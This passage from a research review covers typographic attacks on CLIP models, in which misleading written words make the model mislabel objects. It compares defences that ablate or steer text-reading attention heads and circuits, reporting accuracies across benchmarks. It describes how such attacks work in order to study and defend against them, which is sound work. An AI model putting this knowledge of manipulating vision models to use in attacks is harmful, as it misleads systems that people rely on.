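Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, first found where in the network the written word becomes available. They trained two linear classifiers on the class token after each layer of five CLIP models, one to name the object and one to name the word. Object accuracy improved gradually through the network, while word accuracy stayed low in the early layers, rose sharply in the second half and ended above 99%. Both tended to rise after attention layers and fall after MLPs, so they looked for the cause among the attention heads.

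They added text along the bottom of 10,000 photographs and scored each head by

T = average over images of (attention to text patches / attention to all patches)

counting only attention from the class token. If a head gives 60% of that attention to the class token itself, 30% to patches with text and 10% to other patches, its score on that image is 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75. The text filled the bottom two rows of patches, so in a grid with 14 rows, a head that attended evenly would score about 0.14. Only a few heads scored far above average, all of them in the second half of the network.

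Dyslexify goes through the heads from the highest score to the lowest, switching off each one if doing so improves accuracy on images with misleading words. It stops when accuracy on clean images has fallen by one percentage point or when ten heads in a row have brought no improvement. Switching off a head removes what it adds to the class token but keeps its effect on the patches.

In ViT-B, Dyslexify switched off 8 of the 144 attention heads. Accuracy on ImageNet-100 images with added words rose from 46.9% to 66.8%, recovering almost three quarters of the accuracy lost to the words. Accuracy on images without them went from 74.4% to 75.0%. In the four larger models, Dyslexify switched off between 4.5% and 10.1% of the heads. Accuracy rose by 17 to 22 points on images with added words and fell by less than one point on images without them.

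The procedure selects a head for removal only if this helps on images with added words, so some improvement on similar images is almost guaranteed. The sets of sticky-note photographs are a better test, because Dyslexify selected the heads using printed words. Accuracy on these photographs rose by 9 to 31 points. Dyslexify also worked on WhyLesionCLIP, the skin model in which Dreyer and colleagues had found a reliance on redness. Added words lowered its accuracy on one melanoma dataset from 84.1% to 62.1%, and Dyslexify raised it to 81.4%.

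Hufe and colleagues also showed that they could weaken the attack by forcing the selected heads to attend more to the class token and less to the patches, and strengthen it by doing the reverse. Changing the effect in both directions is better evidence than deletion alone, because damage to a network can change an answer for many reasons but would rarely make CLIP more likely to name the written word. The highest-scoring head in ViT-B also attended strongly to the patches of some supposedly clean ImageNet photographs that turned out to contain watermarks and copyright tags, although nobody had chosen the head for that.

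### Steering along connections

Żukowska and colleagues also used Vi-CD, the method from *Seeing Through Circuits* that tests connections one by one, to look for a circuit behind an attack. They paired each photograph carrying a misleading word with the same photograph without it, and kept the connections that CLIP needed to answer with the word. They did this for 13 words that often misled a ViT-B/32 model.

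They then steered the model instead of cutting the circuit. For each component that sends information through the circuit, they computed a direction *v* for every patch, equal to the average difference between its scaled activations with and without the word. On a new image, they changed the component's output *h* to

h′ = h − α × max(0, c) × v

where *c* measures how much of *v* is present in *h*, and α is the steering strength. If *v* is (1, 0) and *h* is (3, 1), *c* is 3. With α at 1, the result is (0, 1), which removes the text direction and keeps the rest. If *c* is negative, nothing changes.

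| Kind of text | Clean accuracy, before and after | Accuracy with the word, before and after | Answers with the written word, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large word | 57.0% → 55.8% | 34.7% → 50.0% | 39.1% → 2.8% |
| Many small words | 57.1% → 55.7% | 34.7% → 49.1% | 39.4% → 1.6% |
| Words around the border | 57.1% → 49.9% | 34.4% → 45.0% | 39.5% → 3.1% |

The last column is weaker evidence than it looks, because Żukowska and colleagues chose the intervention strength at which the attack's success rate fell by 90%. The more informative result is the drop in clean accuracy, which was a little over one point for large and small words but seven points for words around the border.

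When the image contained one large word, steering raised the share of answers that were wrong in some other way from 26% to 47%. Without steering, the model gets a similar share of clean photographs wrong (43%), so steering seems to restore roughly the model's usual performance on most images.

The unsteered figures are almost the same for all three kinds of text, but elsewhere the paper gives "espresso" a success rate of 47% as one large word, 77% as small words and 80% around the border, so the unsteered figures for small and border text may be wrong. The defence also has an advantage it would lack in practice, because its circuits come from the words used in the attack and its directions are tied to particular patches. A new word in an unexpected place would be a harder test.

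As a control, Żukowska and colleagues steered the same number of random connections. As the steering strength increased, accuracy fell by a similar amount, but the attack's success rate fell much less. With connections taken only from outside the circuit, the success rate barely fell until the model was performing badly, and strong steering up to the middle layers sometimes made the attack more successful.

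The paper gives exact numbers for this control only in a related task, in which CLIP matches photographs with captions and some wrong captions contain words for weapons. Steering the circuit for assault rifles reduced the rate at which CLIP retrieved such captions from 11.7% to 5.2%. Steering random connections reduced it to 9.1%, a drop about 40% as large. The circuit is a better target, but part of the benefit comes from subtracting these directions almost anywhere.

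### Comparing the defences with simpler ones

The three results can't be ranked directly. Joseph et al. and Żukowska et al. used ViT-B/32 models, while the smallest model in *Dyslexify* is a ViT-B/16. Vi-CD's tests share no dataset with the other two and measure the attack's success rate as well as CLIP's accuracy.

Features and heads can be compared indirectly because both have been tested against Defense-Prefix. On ViT-L, Dyslexify, the head-based method, beat Defense-Prefix on RTA-100 (71.0% against 62.2%) and PAINT (76.4% against 71.8%) but lost on Disentangling (60.6% against 82.8%). The difference is only five photographs on PAINT but about 40 of 180 on Disentangling. SAE features were roughly level with Defense-Prefix on a different model, so there is no strong reason to prefer either features or heads.

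Two papers from another group put several defences through the same tests. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, looked for text-reading heads without learning any features. For each head in the last fifth of the network, they drew many random directions *u* and measured how much each patch contributes to the head's output along *u*:

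contribution of patch j = Aⱼ × (Vⱼ − F)

Here Aⱼ is the attention the patch receives, Vⱼ is the strength of *u* in what the patch sends, and F is the attention-weighted average of that strength over all positions. A patch with attention 0.2 and strength 5, where the average is 2, contributes 0.2 × (5 − 2) = 0.6. They ignored negative contributions and scored each head by how much patches with text outweighed the others. By default, they selected heads that scored more than one standard deviation above their layer's average. In those heads, they redirected the class token's attention from the patches to itself.

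A few months later, in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026), the same group replaced the random directions with features from a transcoder that encodes each head's output separately. They also tried a score that needs no added text. It measures the similarity among the images that activate a head's features, since photographs that share only writing usually look very different.

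The table gives averages over the same five CLIP models. The last column covers pictures to which an image generator added words, for example as neon signs or billboards.

| Defence | Clean ImageNet-100 | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | Generated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 55.1% | 51.3% | 54.8% | 57.7% |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4% | 63.6% | 67.8% | 67.8% | 70.1% |
| Dyslexify | 81.3% | 67.0% | 67.6% | 70.1% | 72.8% |
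| Heads found with random directions | 81.0% | 71.7% | 78.7% | 74.7% | 77.0% |
| Heads found with transcoders, by text patches | 81.1% | 70.8% | 75.8% | 71.6% | 76.7% |
| Heads found with transcoders, by image similarity | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% | 70.9% | 75.3% |

Liu and colleagues gave Dyslexify only a small sample of images for its search. Hufe and colleagues used more data and reported averages of 68.5%, 70.7% and 72.2% on the three older sets, which narrows the gap but doesn't close it.

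Random directions did slightly better than transcoder features on all four sets of misleading images when both used the same kind of score. They also needed no training, and the search took less than a minute per model. The learned features' only advantage in this defence was that the image-similarity score works without any pictures of text.

Hufe and colleagues tested an even simpler defence that doesn't require examining CLIP's internals, which is to run an off-the-shelf text detector on each image and blur the text it finds. On ImageNet-100 with added words, this gave higher accuracy than Dyslexify on all five models, by 1.7 points on ViT-B and 10.8 on ViT-G. Accuracy on images without added words stayed within 0.3 points of the original. On these numbers, blurring looks like the better choice for someone who only wants CLIP to ignore writing, although the detector has to run on every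 image, whereas Dyslexify changes the model once.

Other researchers have changed CLIP by training. The paper behind the PAINT photographs fine-tuned the model on pictures with added words and blended the new weights with the old ones, and the paper behind Disentangling learned a transformation of CLIP's output. *Exploring and Leveraging Class Vectors for Classifier Editing* (2025) used learned vectors to make a classifier treat an object with writing on it like the plain object, and reported average accuracies at least as high as those on clean images. No study has compared any of the three internal defences with these methods on the same model. Subtracting a single text direction from CLIP's final image vector would be an especially useful baseline for Joseph and colleagues, who suppressed 495 features at the last layer, and for Vi-CD, whose controls varied the connections but still subtracted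 text directions.

### What a working defence shows

The interventions do confirm that the selected parts matter. Hufe and colleagues also tested whether their modified models were worse at reading. When CLIP had to pick the right word for a cropped picture of text from a short list, ViT-B's accuracy fell from 55.5% to 25.0%, and ViT-H's from 63.5% to 51.3%. These drops are stronger evidence for the label "text-reading heads" than the gains in object recognition, because a general improvement in recognising objects wouldn't make a model worse at reading. But the label is incomplete, since the models can still read a good deal without those heads. The drops also make the modified models less useful to anyone who needs CLIP to read signs or packaging.

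It is less certain what the heads detect. When Liu and colleagues replaced the added words with scrambled letter shapes, the text-patch score ranked the heads of ViT-B/16 in almost the same order (rank correlation 0.98), so the score picks out heads that respond to anything that looks like writing. Even a plain or blank border gave a ranking that predicted fairly well which heads would matter in ViT-B/16, so some of these heads may attend to borders rather than writing. Borders without writing were much less predictive in the larger ViT-H/14.

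Yet CLIP must identify the written word somehow, or it would not label a cat as a goose. The heads might pass on the word's identity, or only pieces that later layers assemble. Switching the heads off would prevent the mislabeling in both cases. One could test which is true by taking these heads' outputs from a picture with "goose" written on it and inserting them into a picture with a different word. If CLIP's answer changed to "goose", the heads would carry the word itself.

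It is also unclear where in the network CLIP processes written words. The heads Hufe and colleagues identified are in the second half of the network, where the word first becomes easy to decode, but Żukowska and colleagues could suppress the attack by steering only connections into early layers. Both findings could be right if early layers detect strokes and letter shapes that later heads turn into words. Each defence would then interrupt a different stage of the same process.

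A defence that works for the class token may also do little for models that read the patches directly, as most vision-language models do. Liu and colleagues switched off the heads they had found in the vision encoders of several such models, then asked the models questions about pictures with misleading text. Accuracy rose by 1.0 to 1.6 points for Qwen3-VL and 1.5 to 1.7 for Gemma 3, and hardly at all for InternVL3.5. The average gains for CLIP were 17 to 27 points.
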